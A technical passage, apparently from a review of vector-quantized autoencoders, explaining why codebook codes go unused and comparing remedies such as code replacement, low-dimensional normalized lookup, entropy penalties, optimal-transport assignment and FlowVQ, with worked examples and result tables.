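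Resets also helped in a 2026 ablation on full ImageNet in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, which trained a one-codebook and a two-codebook network for 300 epochs each. Both networks are tiny by current standards, with one to two million parameters, and their codebooks have at most 8,192 codes. The result is therefore weak evidence about codebooks of 65,536 codes or more, where the batch problem is worst.

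### Does replacement only treat the symptom?

Huh and colleagues object that replacement deals with codes after they have become inactive and does not address the cause. Their objection holds in the example on the line. A successful replacement puts the codes at 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6, exactly on the outputs. If the encoder then shifts the outputs by another 1.6, all three are again assigned to the last code, and the other two codes have to be replaced again.

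But the mismatch between codes and outputs is part of the cause, and replacement reduces it. Huh and colleagues suggest that replacement works because resampling gradually makes the codebook resemble the outputs, though it has to happen at almost every step. Their reconstruction experiments allow a fairer test of the objection because they combine replacement with methods aimed at the cause. Those methods are a shift and scale shared by all code vectors, and changes to the timing of codebook and network updates. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths.

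| Version | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VQ-VAE | 5.65 | 10.02 |
| Replacement only | 4.07 | 4.77 |
| Methods aimed at the cause only | 4.00 | 6.60 |
| Both | 1.81 | 3.84 |

The other methods did not remove the cause of collapse, since adding replacement to them cut error by a further 55% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CelebA. On CelebA, replacement alone also did better than they did. But replacement was not sufficient either, since adding the other methods to it reduced error again on both data sets. On CelebA, perplexity fell slightly when they were added, from 676 to 650, so the improvement there did not come from spreading usage more evenly. More accurate gradients for the encoder are a likelier explanation.

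Replacing dead codes helps little when the network can do nearly as well without the codebook. Dhariwal and colleagues first tried a hierarchical VQ-VAE for music. Its most compressed level was hardly used and sometimes collapsed completely, because information could pass through the less compressed levels instead. They solved this by training a separate autoencoder for each level.

A practitioner can test the objection on a particular network by saving a checkpoint halfway through training and continuing from it twice at the same learning rate, once with replacement and once without. If the codes stay in use without replacement, the cause was confined to early training and replacement has fixed it. If they start to die again, the encoder's outputs are still changing faster than the codebook can follow.

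## Looking codes up in few dimensions or by angle

Another remedy for dead codes is to change the space in which the layer compares encoder outputs with code vectors, so that fewer codes start too far from the outputs to be chosen. Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN*, made two such changes to VQGAN, an image tokenizer that trains a VQ-VAE together with a discriminator, which learns to tell reconstructions from originals. Their version, ViT-VQGAN, projects each encoder output down to a few dimensions before the lookup (factorized codes) and compares vectors by direction alone (ℓ₂-normalized codes).

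### The lookup step by step

Suppose the encoder output z has D dimensions and the lookup uses M, which is much smaller. In ViT-VQGAN, D was 768 and M was typically 32 or 8. The code vectors also have M dimensions, and the layer does the following:

1. Multiply z by a learned matrix to get a short vector, y = W_in z.
2. Divide y and every code vector by their lengths, giving ŷ and ê₁, …, ê_K.
3. Select the code k whose ê_k is closest to ŷ.
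4. Multiply the selected code vector by a second learned matrix, W_out, to return to D dimensions, and pass the result to the decoder.

The codebook and commitment losses compare ŷ with ê_k. Step 3 still uses Euclidean distance, but between unit vectors

‖ŷ − ê_j‖² = 1 + 1 − 2ŷ·ê_j = 2 − 2 cos θ_j

where θ_j is the angle between them. The smallest distance therefore belongs to the largest cosine, and the lookup ranks codes by cosine similarity.

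A lookup by angle can select a different code than a plain lookup. In the first worked example, the code vectors were (1, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 5), and codes 2 and 3 were dead. An output at (2, 0.5) is closer to (1, 1) than to (4, 0), with squared distances of 1.25 and 4.25, so a plain lookup selects code 1. But the angle between the output and (4, 0) is 14 degrees, compared with 31 degrees for (1, 1), so a lookup by angle selects code 2.

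*High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2023) prints equations in which W_out multiplies the code vector at its stored length. The paper's codebook loss does not constrain that length, because it depends only on direction. Multiplying ê_k by W_out instead avoids the problem. A rule that replaces dead codes also has to copy y into the codebook, because z has the wrong number of dimensions.

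### Why the length of a code vector matters

A plain lookup disadvantages long code vectors because the ‖e_j‖² term adds more to their squared distance, whatever their direction. In many dimensions, even a 20% difference in length is hard to offset with a better direction.

Suppose an output of length 1 is compared with two code vectors, a of length 1.2 and b of length 1, which point in independent random directions, with all directions equally likely. If c_a and c_b are the cosines of their angles with the output, the squared distances are

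1 + 1.44 − 2.4c_a for a, and 1 + 1 − 2c_b for b

so a wins when

1.2c_a − c_b > 0.22

Each cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d in d dimensions, because it is one coordinate of a random unit vector, whose d squared coordinates add up to 1. The left-hand side therefore has a standard deviation of √(1.44 + 1)/√d, or 1.56/√d. In 256 dimensions that is 0.098, so a wins only if the left-hand side is 2.25 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about 1% of the time if its distribution is roughly normal. In 8 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.55, the threshold is only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a wins about 35% of the time. After normalization, each code wins half the time in any number of dimensions.

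The long code is at a greater disadvantage in a full codebook, where it must be closer to the encoder output than every other code. Under the same assumptions, a code of length 1.2 among 1,023 codes of length 1 gets about a third of an even share of assignments in 8 dimensions and less than a ten-thousandth of an even share in 256 dimensions.

The assumptions fit the start of training better than the end, because once a code vector has moved towards its outputs, its direction is no longer independent of theirs. The penalty also shrinks for longer outputs, since an output of length r lowers the threshold from 0.22 to 0.22/r. But many codes are lost at the start, and a code that is never chosen early on never moves.

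Normalization also removes any mismatch in scale between the codebook and the outputs. It limits how far the outputs can move from a dead code, since two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. Weight decay is less dangerous too, because shrinking an unused code vector doesn't change its direction.

### Why fewer dimensions help

Random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. If 8,192 code vectors point in random directions, the one nearest to a given output is typically about 20 degrees away in 8 dimensions and about 77 degrees away in 256.

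One code can take over more easily in many dimensions than in few. Suppose that in 256 dimensions a code has moved to within 45 degrees of a tight group of outputs. It is now closer to all of them than any code that has not moved, so it is selected for the whole group and the other codes stay where they are. In 8 dimensions, a code 45 degrees away would not be selected for any of the outputs, because other codes already lie within about 20 degrees of each one. Several codes can then be selected for parts of the group and start learning.

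Kumar and colleagues offer a different intuition, that the lookup uses only the principal components of the output, the directions in which it varies most. Training doesn't guarantee this, because neither of the losses that train W_in, reconstruction and commitment, requires principal components.

Both changes make it less likely that a code's region is empty, but neither sends a gradient to an unselected code, so a code that loses all its outputs stays where it is in the lookup space. If random starting directions are the main problem, the number of dimensions should matter much less when the codes start from data and a rule resets the dead ones. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* used both remedies, so it is a good test of this, and its results appear below.

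### The ablations of 2021 to 2024

The two changes became common in tokenizers largely because of three sets of ablations. The first two, on images, varied the lookup dimension while keeping normalization on. Yu and colleagues used 8,192 codes and counted usage over batches of 256 test images, an average of 32 assignments per code. Sun and colleagues adopted both changes for LlamaGen, with 16,384 codes. They counted usage over a short queue, so the measured figure could reach only about 98% at most, even if all codes were used equally often.

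| Lookup dimensions | ViT-VQGAN usage | ViT-VQGAN rFID | LlamaGen usage | LlamaGen rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4% | 3.68 | 0.29% | 9.21 |
| 128 | 14% | 2.77 | – | – |
| 64 | 37% | 2.50 | – | – |
| 32 | 96% | 1.55 | 20.9% | 3.22 |
| 16 | 95% | 1.50 | – | – |
| 8 | 96% | 1.52 | 97.0% | 2.19 |
| 4 | 96% | 3.68 | 82.0% | 9.88 |

LlamaGen's 0.29% is about 48 codes. Both tokenizers did well at 8 dimensions and badly at 256 and 4, but the reasons at 256 and 4 were different. ViT-VQGAN left nearly all its codes unused at 256 dimensions. At 4 it used 96% of them but reconstructed images no better than at 256, so the code vectors had become too limited.

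At 32 dimensions, ViT-VQGAN kept nearly all its codes, while LlamaGen lost about four fifths. Batch size may be part of the reason. ViT-VQGAN trained on 262,144 assignments per step, or 32 per code, and LlamaGen on 32,768, or 2 per code. When a codebook gets fewer updates, less encoder drift is enough to leave codes unused. The networks also differ in architecture. When Yu and colleagues replaced ViT-VQGAN's transformer with a convolutional network, the type LlamaGen uses, usage at 32 dimensions fell from 96% to 63%.

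Removing normalization from ViT-VQGAN hurt it more than raising the dimension to 256 did, with usage falling to 2% and rFID rising to 5.44. The length handicap probably doesn't explain all of this. The code vectors started from a normal distribution whose scale may not have matched the encoder's outputs, and without normalization nothing corrected any mismatch.

The third set of ablations comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose audio codec has nine residual codebooks of 1,024 codes each. They measured bitrate efficiency, the total entropy of the codebooks as a share of the maximum, which equals the average entropy efficiency of the nine codebooks. The last column is the signal-to-distortion ratio in decibels, where higher is better.

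| Lookup dimensions | Bitrate efficiency | Signal-to-distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 2.22 |
| 4 | 97% | 7.15 |
| 8 | 99% | 9.12 |
| 32 | 98% | 9.05 |
| 256 | 59% | 5.09 |

An efficiency of 59% means an average of 5.9 bits per codebook, the same as using only about 60 of the 1,024 codes evenly. At 2 dimensions the problem is again the code vectors. Unit vectors there lie on a circle, so each codebook could describe only an angle, however many codes it had.

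The codec trained without k-means initialization or restarts, which Kumar and colleagues count as an advantage. A version that learned its codebooks by moving average, a method that needs both, was only slightly behind, with an efficiency of 97% and a ratio of 8.33. The older remedies therefore also worked, and factorized lookup improved on them modestly with less code to maintain.

Codebook usage also depended on the rest of the training setup. Training the same codec without discriminators lowered its efficiency from 99% to 62%, with the lookup unchanged. Anyone who copies these settings into a network with different losses should measure usage again.

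### A controlled pair from 2026

All three papers used codebooks of 16,384 codes or fewer for these sweeps, and tokenizer codebooks have since grown. *NSVQ* more recently compared 128 and 8 dimensions at 65,536 codes, using the same lookup method, training budget and ImageNet images for both. At 128 dimensions, the network used 1.4% of its codes (about 900) and had an rFID of 5.33. At 8 dimensions, it used all of them and had an rFID of 2.63.

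This is the clearest evidence that the number of dimensions matters by itself. At 128 dimensions, the method didn't use a larger share of its codes than a plain quantizer, so most of the benefit must come from reducing the dimension. The paper reports one run of each, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

Looking codes up in few dimensions does not guarantee that all of them are used. The speech codec in *UMelCodec* uses factorized lookup, but about 30% of its codes went unused when the codebook had 16,384. Its speech quality peaked at 8,192 codes and was slightly lower at 16,384.

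### What few dimensions cost

After step 4, every vector that reaches the decoder is a combination of the M columns of W_out. With M = 8, all the code vectors lie in an 8-dimensional slice of a space that may have hundreds of dimensions, and the decoder gets no information about how the encoder's output varied outside that slice. Normalization removes one more degree of freedom, because a unit vector in M dimensions has only M − 1 free coordinates. The encoder can learn to put the most useful information inside the slice, so less is lost than the drop in dimensions suggests, but some loss is unavoidable.

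The codebook's size limits how much information can be lost by looking codes up in fewer dimensions. A choice among 8,192 codes carries at most 13 bits. Over 256 dimensions, that is 0.05 bits per dimension, far too little to describe each one separately. Over 8 dimensions it is 1.6 bits each, enough for about three distinguishable levels. Over 4 it is 3.25 bits each, so the codebook describes a few properties of the output very precisely and leaves out the rest. This would explain why quality collapsed at 4 dimensions in both image tokenizers even though most codes stayed in use.

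*NSVQ* gives some idea of how much low-dimensional lookup still hurts reconstruction at 65,536 codes. Methods that kept 128 dimensions and still used every code reached rFIDs of 2.10 to 2.43, compared with 2.63 for lookup in 8 dimensions. Those methods differ in other ways too, so the gap may not be due to dimension alone. But it suggests that low dimension is a good way to prevent collapse, though not necessarily the best choice when something else already prevents it.

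*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* found that varying the code dimension from 8 to 128 made little difference when the codes were in use. Its networks initialized the codes from encoder outputs and reset inactive ones. With 8,192 codes, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, was 35.3 decibels at 8 dimensions and 35.1 at 128. The corresponding difference was enormous in older image tokenizers because codebook usage collapsed. Below 8 dimensions, however, the quality of these small networks also dropped sharply, as would be expected if the code vectors, rather than dead codes, were the limit there.

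### Choosing the dimension

Eight dimensions is a sensible place to start. It was the best setting, or very close to it, in all four sweeps, which covered codebooks from 1,024 to 16,384 codes. But the sweeps used widely spaced values, and Sun and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues tested nothing between 8 and 32 dimensions, so the best number may not be exactly 8. For a codebook of 65,536 codes, 16 dimensions is worth trying, since it would still leave one bit per dimension.

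Short training runs at 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions are usually enough to choose the dimension, provided that each run records codebook usage as well as reconstruction error on held-out data. If the error is high and many codes are dead, the dimension is too high or the codebook needs another remedy. If the error is high and nearly all the codes are in use, the dimension is probably too low. Training the same autoencoder with W_in and W_out but no quantizer shows how much error comes from reducing the outputs to M dimensions, which no codebook can remove.

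When the network needs more capacity, *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* recommends enlarging the codebook before increasing the code dimension. At 8 dimensions, going from 1,024 to 8,192 codes raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 34.1 to 35.3 decibels, while none of the higher dimensions improved on 8.

Splitting the output into parts adds dimensions without making any single lookup harder. *Product-Quantised Image Representation for High-Quality Image Synthesis* found that a single codebook used its codes less evenly as the dimension rose, and that usage became more even with more parts. In *ESC*, Gu and Diao (2024) combined splitting with both of Yu and colleagues' changes in a speech codec whose quantizer receives very long vectors. The codec cuts each vector into parts, projects every part down, and looks it up by angle in its own codebook. With three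 parts, 8 dimensions per part and 1,024 codes per codebook, such a layer would carry up to 30 bits in 24 dimensions, although each lookup would still involve only 1,024 codes in 8 dimensions. However, each position would need three symbols instead of one, which makes the sequence longer or more complicated for any generative model that has to predict it.

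## Penalties and assignment rules that spread usage

Looking codes up in few dimensions or by angle leaves fewer of them unreachable, but neither change trains the network to use them all. To spread usage, a practitioner can add a penalty for uneven usage to the loss, or replace the nearest-code rule with one that shares the encoder outputs among the codes, as DeSieno's conscience mechanism did for fixed data.

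### The entropy penalty

The nearest-code rule has no useful gradient, so the usual penalty works with soft assignments. For an encoder output z, code j gets the weight

q_j(z) = exp(−‖z − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_m exp(−‖z − e_m‖² / τ)

where τ is a temperature. Let q̄ be the average of these weights over the N outputs in a batch. The entropy H(q̄) measures how uncertain the code is before anyone has seen the output, and the average of H(q(zᵢ)) measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, the number of bits that the soft code carries about the output. Training should make it large, so the penalty is its negative:

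L_ent = (1/N) Σᵢ H(q(zᵢ)) − H(q̄)

The first part, the confidence term, is low when each output strongly favours one code. The second part, the diversity term, is low when the batch as a whole spreads evenly over the codebook. The table gives both terms, in bits, for an example with four inputs and four codes.

| Soft assignments in the batch | Mean entropy of each | Entropy of the average | Penalty |
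|---|---|---|---|
| Every input spread evenly over all four codes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Every input certain of code 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two inputs certain of code 1, two of code 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Each input 70% on its own code, 10% on each other code | 1.36 | 2 | −0.64 |
| Each input certain of its own code | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Without the confidence term, the first row would score as well as the last. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) tested the diversity term alone in networks that mix code vectors by their soft weights during training and select a single code afterwards. The weights stayed spread over several codes, so the decoder received different vectors at test time than in training, and reconstruction got worse. The diversity term worked only when the network also sampled codes at random during training and passed on one at a time.

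### The diversity loss of wav2vec 2.0

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) use the diversity term without the confidence term in the speech model *wav2vec 2.0*. They hide about half of the time steps in a recording and train the network to pick the correct quantized vector for each hidden step from among 100 distractors. Each vector combines one code from each of two codebooks of 320. The network picks each code by adding random noise to a set of learned scores and taking the highest, which avoids the problem of vague assignments. The scores don't depend on the distance to a code vector either, so an unused code can be chosen wherever its vector lies.

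The printed loss is the negative entropy of average use, summed over the two codebooks and divided by 640, the total number of codes. The team's software instead uses

(640 − P₁ − P₂) / 640

where P₁ and P₂ are the perplexities of the two codebooks. Baevski and colleagues call the two forms equivalent. They have the same optimum, but their scales differ. The entropy form varies by only 0.018 between total collapse and perfectly even use, and the perplexity form by almost 1. Anyone who copies the paper's weight of 0.1 into the printed formula will get a penalty about 55 times weaker.

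*Wav2vec-C* (2021) reports a test in which wav2vec 2.0 used 15% of the 102,400 possible pairs of codes, despite its diversity loss. That figure doesn't by itself show that codes were dead, because the loss rewards even use of each codebook, not of the pairs. If each code in one codebook always occurred with the same code in the other, all 640 codes could be in use and only 320 pairs, or 0.3%, would occur. Wav2vec-C, which also has to reconstruct its input from the codes, used every pair.

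### Stochastic quantization

Takida, Shibuya and colleagues (2022), in *SQ-VAE*, suspected that collapse comes from the hand-designed parts of VQ-VAE training, including the stop-gradient, the moving average and the optional codebook resets. They replaced these with the random code selection described earlier, which they derive by treating an encoder output as a code vector plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². If all codes are equally likely in advance, Bayes' theorem gives selection probabilities equal to the soft assignment in the entropy penalty, with τ = 2σ². The network learns σ², and therefore the temperature. *HQ-VAE* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, names this trainable variance as the main difference from earlier methods that sampled codes by distance. During training, selection starts random and gradually becomes deterministic without a schedule, which Takida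 and colleagues call self-annealing. This probably happens because random choices reduce accuracy more as the decoder learns finer detail, so training shrinks σ².

SQ-VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, as ordinary variational autoencoders do. With equally likely codes, such a bound rewards entropy in each assignment, whereas the entropy penalty discourages it. *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding* (2026) finds a similar term in its objective for HuBERT, another speech model, and describes its purpose as similar to that of wav2vec 2.0's diversity loss. The resemblance is only partial, because if every output were split evenly between codes 1 and 2, each assignment would have one bit of entropy but every other code would still be dead.

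### Where soft assignments fail

Like random selection, the penalty has little effect on distant codes, because soft weights fall exponentially with squared distance. If the winning code is at squared distance 1 from an output and an idle code is at squared distance 10, the idle code's weight is about 0.0001 at a temperature of 1 and 10⁻³⁹ at 0.1. The penalty's gradient for a code is proportional to this weight, so the idle code hardly moves under plain gradient descent. Adam would scale up the gradient at a temperature of 1, but the gradient at 0.1 is practically zero.

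Raising the temperature to 10 gives the idle code 29% of the weight. But the layer still assigns every such output to the code with the higher weight, so actual use is 100–0 even though the soft average is 71–29. It therefore helps to monitor the selected codes as well as the penalty.

The penalty can also have no gradient when the codebook has collapsed. Suppose every output in the batch puts 99.99% of its weight on code 1 and 0.01% on code 2. The diversity term pushes weight toward code 2, the confidence term pushes it away, and the two effects cancel exactly. Mutual information is never negative, so the penalty of 0 in this state is its maximum, where the gradient is zero. Real outputs differ slightly, which gives the penalty some gradient, but weighting the diversity term more heavily is a safer way to escape collapse.

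If a batch has fewer outputs than the codebook has codes and assignments are confident, the entropy of the average assignment is highest when no two outputs share a code. The penalty therefore pushes outputs that belong together, such as several patches of the same sky, toward different codes.

*Soft Convex Quantization* avoids the exponential by choosing weights that rebuild the output. It minimises

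‖z − Σ_j P_j e_j‖² + λ‖P − P̃‖²

over weights P that are at least zero and add up to 1, where P̃ puts all its weight on the nearest code. If the output is at 1 and two code vectors are at 0 and 4, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 rebuild it exactly, so the distant code gets a substantial gradient when λ is small. The softmax at a temperature of 1 would give it a weight of 0.0003. However, the decoder receives a continuous mixture in place of a single code. The paper reports up to ten times better reconstruction and codebook usage than ordinary vector quantization, but a mixture can carry far more than log₂ K bits, so the reconstruction result says little about discrete codes.

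### Assignment by optimal transport

An assignment rule can also give every code a share of the batch directly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Local Pitfalls in Vector Quantization via Optimal Transport*, present OptVQ, which looks for the cheapest way to divide N outputs among K codes. Let D_ij be the distance from output i to code j, and A_ij the share of output i that goes to code j. OptVQ minimises

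Σ A_ij D_ij − H(A)/ε

subject to each output's shares adding up to 1 and each code receiving a total of N/K. (The paper prints a total of 1 for each code, which is possible only if N = K.) The entropy term smooths the solution, and a smaller ε means more smoothing.

The Sinkhorn algorithm approximately solves the problem of assigning outputs evenly across codes. It starts from exp(−εD), where D contains the distances between outputs and codes. It scales each output's row to add up to 1, then scales each code's column to a common total, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues found that five rounds were enough. They also standardise the distances in each batch, because large distances would turn every entry into zero. Each output is then assigned to the code with the largest value in its row.

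Suppose that code A is at 0, code B is at 1, and the outputs are at 2 and 3. With squared distances, ε = 1 and no standardising, the shares develop as follows:

| Stage | Output 2 to A | Output 2 to B | Output 3 to A | Output 3 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| Rows scaled | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Columns scaled | 0.876 | 0.490 | 0.124 | 0.510 |
| After many rounds | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

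The nearest-code rule would send both outputs to B and leave A dead. Under OptVQ, the output at 2 selects A, and the codebook loss then pulls A to 2 and B to 3. Once the codes lie on the outputs, the transport rule and the nearest-code rule agree. Until then, an output's code depends on the rest of the batch, so the same image could get different codes in different batches. Anyone who plans to use the nearest-code rule after training should check that it selects the same codes as the transport rule.

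Zhang and colleagues report that OptVQ used 100% of its codes in all their tests, with codebooks of up to 16,384 codes. Some of the baselines were easy to beat. On CIFAR-10, the plain VQ-VAE used only one of its 1,024 codes. On ImageNet, OptVQ had an rFID of 1.00 with 16,384 codes, compared with 3.64 for a VQGAN with the same codebook size, but OptVQ used four codes per position and VQGAN used one. The fairest comparison in the table is with Mo-VQGAN, which also used four codes per position and had an rFID of 1.12 with only 1,024 codes. OptVQ's advantage over Mo-VQGAN is small, and its larger codebook may account for it.

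The constraint does not guarantee that every code is used either. It applies to the shares, but the final selection keeps only each output's largest share, so a code that never has the largest share goes unused. Zeng and Shi (2026), in *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook*, note that this is more likely with heavy smoothing.

### Matching the two distributions

Wasserstein VQ, from *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, keeps the nearest-code rule and moves the whole codebook towards the outputs. It treats both sets of vectors as normal distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, and adds the distance between them to the loss:

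L_W = √( ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½) )

In one dimension this is √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. In the example of three codes on a line, the codes were at 0, 1 and 2 when the outputs shifted to 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. The standard deviations are equal and the means differ by 1.6, so the loss is 1.6. Its gradient is −1/3 for every code, including the two that no output selects, so all three codes move right together. The gradient does not reach the encoder, so this loss does not constrain the distribution of the encoder's outputs.

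On ImageNet with 100,000 codes, Wasserstein VQ used all of them and had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.88 decibels, compared with 3% usage and 25.13 decibels for a moving-average codebook. A forward and backward pass through a Wasserstein VQ layer of that size took 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.66 for a plain layer and 10.6 for the online clustering method. In tests on face photographs, utilization reached 100% at a loss weight of 0.01, and performance stayed stable up to a weight of 1.

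Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes. For example, if half the outputs are at −1 and half at 1, a codebook normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has zero loss, yet the outputs select only two of its codes. The paper reports that its encoder outputs are close to normal, even in the least normal of their eight dimensions. It also offers an alternative loss that requires no assumption about shape and performs about as well, but the computation grows with the square of the number of outputs and codes.

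### FlowVQ

FlowVQ, which Zeng and Shi published in October 2026, follows the shape of the distribution more closely. It uses a flow model, a small network that learns to carry points gradually from a simple distribution to a complicated one. The procedure is:

1. Place K points in a normal distribution so that each represents about the same probability.
2. Train the flow model to carry normally distributed points to the current encoder outputs.
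3. Send the K points through the flow and use their destinations as code vectors.
4. Send 50K further points through the flow and run a few rounds of k-means on them to centre the code vectors.
5. Train the encoder and decoder as usual, keep updating the flow, and repeat steps 3 and 4 at intervals, every 1,000 training steps in the image experiments.

With four codes in one dimension, the starting points are at the middles of the four quarters of the distribution, −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. If the outputs are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, an ideal flow moves the starting points to 0.70, 2.36, 3.64 and 5.30. The outer codes then receive 23% of the outputs each and the inner ones 27% each. A code's position never depends on whether an output selected it earlier, so a dead code still moves at the next update.

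Zeng and Shi compared FlowVQ with other quantizers on CIFAR-10, using the same encoder and decoder. VQ-GAN+ has an ordinary learned codebook, and lookup-free quantization rounds each coordinate to one of two fixed values. The table gives the results for 16,384 codes, where the maximum entropy is 14 bits.

| Quantizer | Entropy penalty | Codes in use | Entropy (bits) | rFID | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
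|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-GAN+ | No | 2.6% | 8.71 | 1.93 | 24.79 |
| VQ-GAN+ | Yes | 2.8% | 8.57 | 1.65 | 24.82 |
| Lookup-free | No | 0.8% | 5.91 | 2.95 | 22.57 |
| Lookup-free | Yes | 100% | 13.83 | 2.03 | 24.96 |
| OptVQ | Built in | 100% | 13.94 | 1.72 | 25.78 |
| FlowVQ | No | 100% | 13.97 | 1.40 | 26.50 |
| FlowVQ | Yes | 100% | 13.97 | 1.39 | 26.72 |

Removing the entropy penalty cut the share of codes used by lookup-free quantization from 100% to 0.8% but hardly affected use of the learned codebook. A likely explanation is that the exponential weights make the penalty act almost only on nearby codes. Lookup-free codes lie on a fixed grid, so every code has neighbours one coordinate away and the encoder can easily move an output between them. Dead codes in a learned codebook can lie far from every output, where the penalty has little effect. The penalty also had little to even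 out among the roughly 430 live codes of VQ-GAN+, which were used almost evenly without it, since 430 equally used codes have an entropy of 8.75 bits.

The penalty is not always enough for lookup-free quantization either. With 1,024 codes, the quantizer used only 50.0% of them, exactly the share it would use if one of the ten coordinates had the same sign for every output.

The comparison comes from the FlowVQ paper itself, which does not report variation between runs, so small differences are weak evidence. FlowVQ's lead of about 1.7 decibels over VQ-GAN+ in signal-to-noise ratio is more convincing than its lead in rFID. On a single graphics card, FlowVQ took about 16% longer to train than VQ-GAN+.

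### Is even usage the right goal?

Even use is not optimal for a single normally distributed output. If the output has a variance of 1 and each of four codes covers a quarter of the outputs, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.140. The best four-code quantizer has an error of 0.118. It places the outer codes further out, where outputs are rare but can add large squared errors, and uses each outer code 16% of the time, compared with 34% for each inner code.

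High-resolution theory gives the general rule for codebooks large enough that the density of outputs, p, barely changes within one region. Let the K codes have density Kλ(z), where λ integrates to 1. A region near z has volume 1/(Kλ), so its width in d dimensions is proportional to (Kλ)^(−1/d) and its squared error to (Kλ)^(−2/d). The total error is therefore proportional to

K^(−2/d) ∫ p(z) λ(z)^(−2/d) dz

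Minimising this while λ integrates to 1 requires p·λ^(−2/d − 1) to be the same everywhere, which gives

λ ∝ p^(d/(d+2))

The probability that an output falls in a region is its density times the region's volume, p/(Kλ), so

probability of a code ∝ p^(2/(d+2))

*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* gives the exponent for the code density as (d+2)/d, but it should be d/(d+2). Both exponents approach 1 as the dimension d grows, so the paper's conclusion still holds that in high dimensions the code density should roughly match the density of the outputs.

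The table applies the rule to two regions, one 1,000 times as dense as the other. The last column gives the perplexity of the best codebook for normally distributed outputs, as a share of K.

| Dimensions | Ratio of code usage, dense to sparse | Best perplexity / K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81% |
| 2 | 32 | 82% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 91% |
| 64 | 1.2 | 99% |

Nearly even use is therefore a reasonable target for eight-dimensional lookup if the outputs are close to normal, though pushing perplexity from 91% of K to 100% would slightly increase the error. The relevant dimension is the number of directions in which the outputs actually vary, which can be much smaller than the length of the vectors. The formula is also less reliable in many dimensions, because 16,384 codes in 64 dimensions are far too few for the density to be constant within each region.

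Experiments confirm that using more codes doesn't by itself make a codebook better. On CIFAR-10, VQ-GAN+ with the penalty used about 460 codes, while OptVQ used 16,384. VQ-GAN+ still had a slightly better rFID, although OptVQ had the better signal-to-noise ratio. The contrast is sharper in Zeng and Shi's test on crystal structures, which measured how often the decoder's output matched the original structure. The codebooks had 8,192 codes, and those of OptVQ and the ordinary VQ-VAE were initialized with k-means.

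| Quantizer | Codes in use | Matching structures |
|---|---|---|
| OptVQ, ε = 10 | 7,110 | 17.9% |
| OptVQ, ε = 1 | 1,311 | 53.3% |
| Ordinary VQ-VAE | 3,192 | 78.4% |
| FlowVQ | 7,178 | 90.8% |

The best and worst quantizers used almost the same number of codes. OptVQ can assign an output to a distant code to spread usage evenly, which may have reduced accuracy here more than the extra codes improved it. Low diversity can even help. In the *Wav2vec-C* experiments, a version that used less than 1% of its code pairs was more robust to noisy speech than the one that used them all, though it improved less on clean speech.

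Even code usage is harder to justify for language because its features differ enormously in frequency. By Zipf's law, the r-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r. Suppose encoder outputs form 1,024 tight clusters, one for each feature of the text, with frequencies that follow this law. A codebook with one code per cluster would have almost no quantization error in any number of dimensions. High-resolution theory doesn't apply because the density is not smooth. The most common code would take 13% of assignments, and perplexity would be about 182, or 18% of K.

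Perfectly even use would damage this codebook. The most common feature would need about 136 codes, and the 888 rarest would share about 275, so a person reading the codes could no longer tell many rare features apart. To prevent dead codes without forcing even use, a designer could apply the diversity term only while the entropy of average use is below a chosen floor. The ideal entropy here is 7.5 of the possible 10 bits, so a floor of 7 bits would discourage collapse without changing the natural frequencies.

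## Codebooks whose vectors move together

Wasserstein VQ moves every code vector at each step because its penalty depends on all of them. Sharing parameters among the code vectors can do the same without a penalty, because an update to the selected code also changes the others. The simplest method shares one shift and one scale across the codebook, while later ones share a linear layer or a small network. Two methods from 2026 keep the code vectors separate and instead pull unselected codes directly towards the encoder outputs.

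### A shared shift and scale

Huh and colleagues store a vector a_j for each code and compute the code vector from it:

e_j = m + s ∘ a_j

All codes share the shift m and the scale s, which have one value per dimension, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Suppose code i wins and the codebook loss has gradient g with respect to e_i. A gradient step with learning rate η changes m by −ηg and s by −ηg ∘ a_i, so every losing code j moves by

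−ηg ∘ (1 + a_i ∘ a_j)

The 1 comes from the shift, which moves all codes equally.

Moving a code does not guarantee that an output will select it. In the example of three codes on a line, the codes were at 0, 1 and 2 when the outputs moved to 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. If the a_j stay at 0, 1 and 2 and small gradient steps train only the shift and scale, training stops at m = 0.1 and s = 1.5, which puts the codes at 0.1, 1.6 and 3.1. Code A has moved only because the shared shift and scale changed to fit the other two codes to the outputs, and still no output selects it. The error is 0.17, the same as without sharing.

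A second version sets the shift and scale from running averages, so that the codebook has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the outputs:

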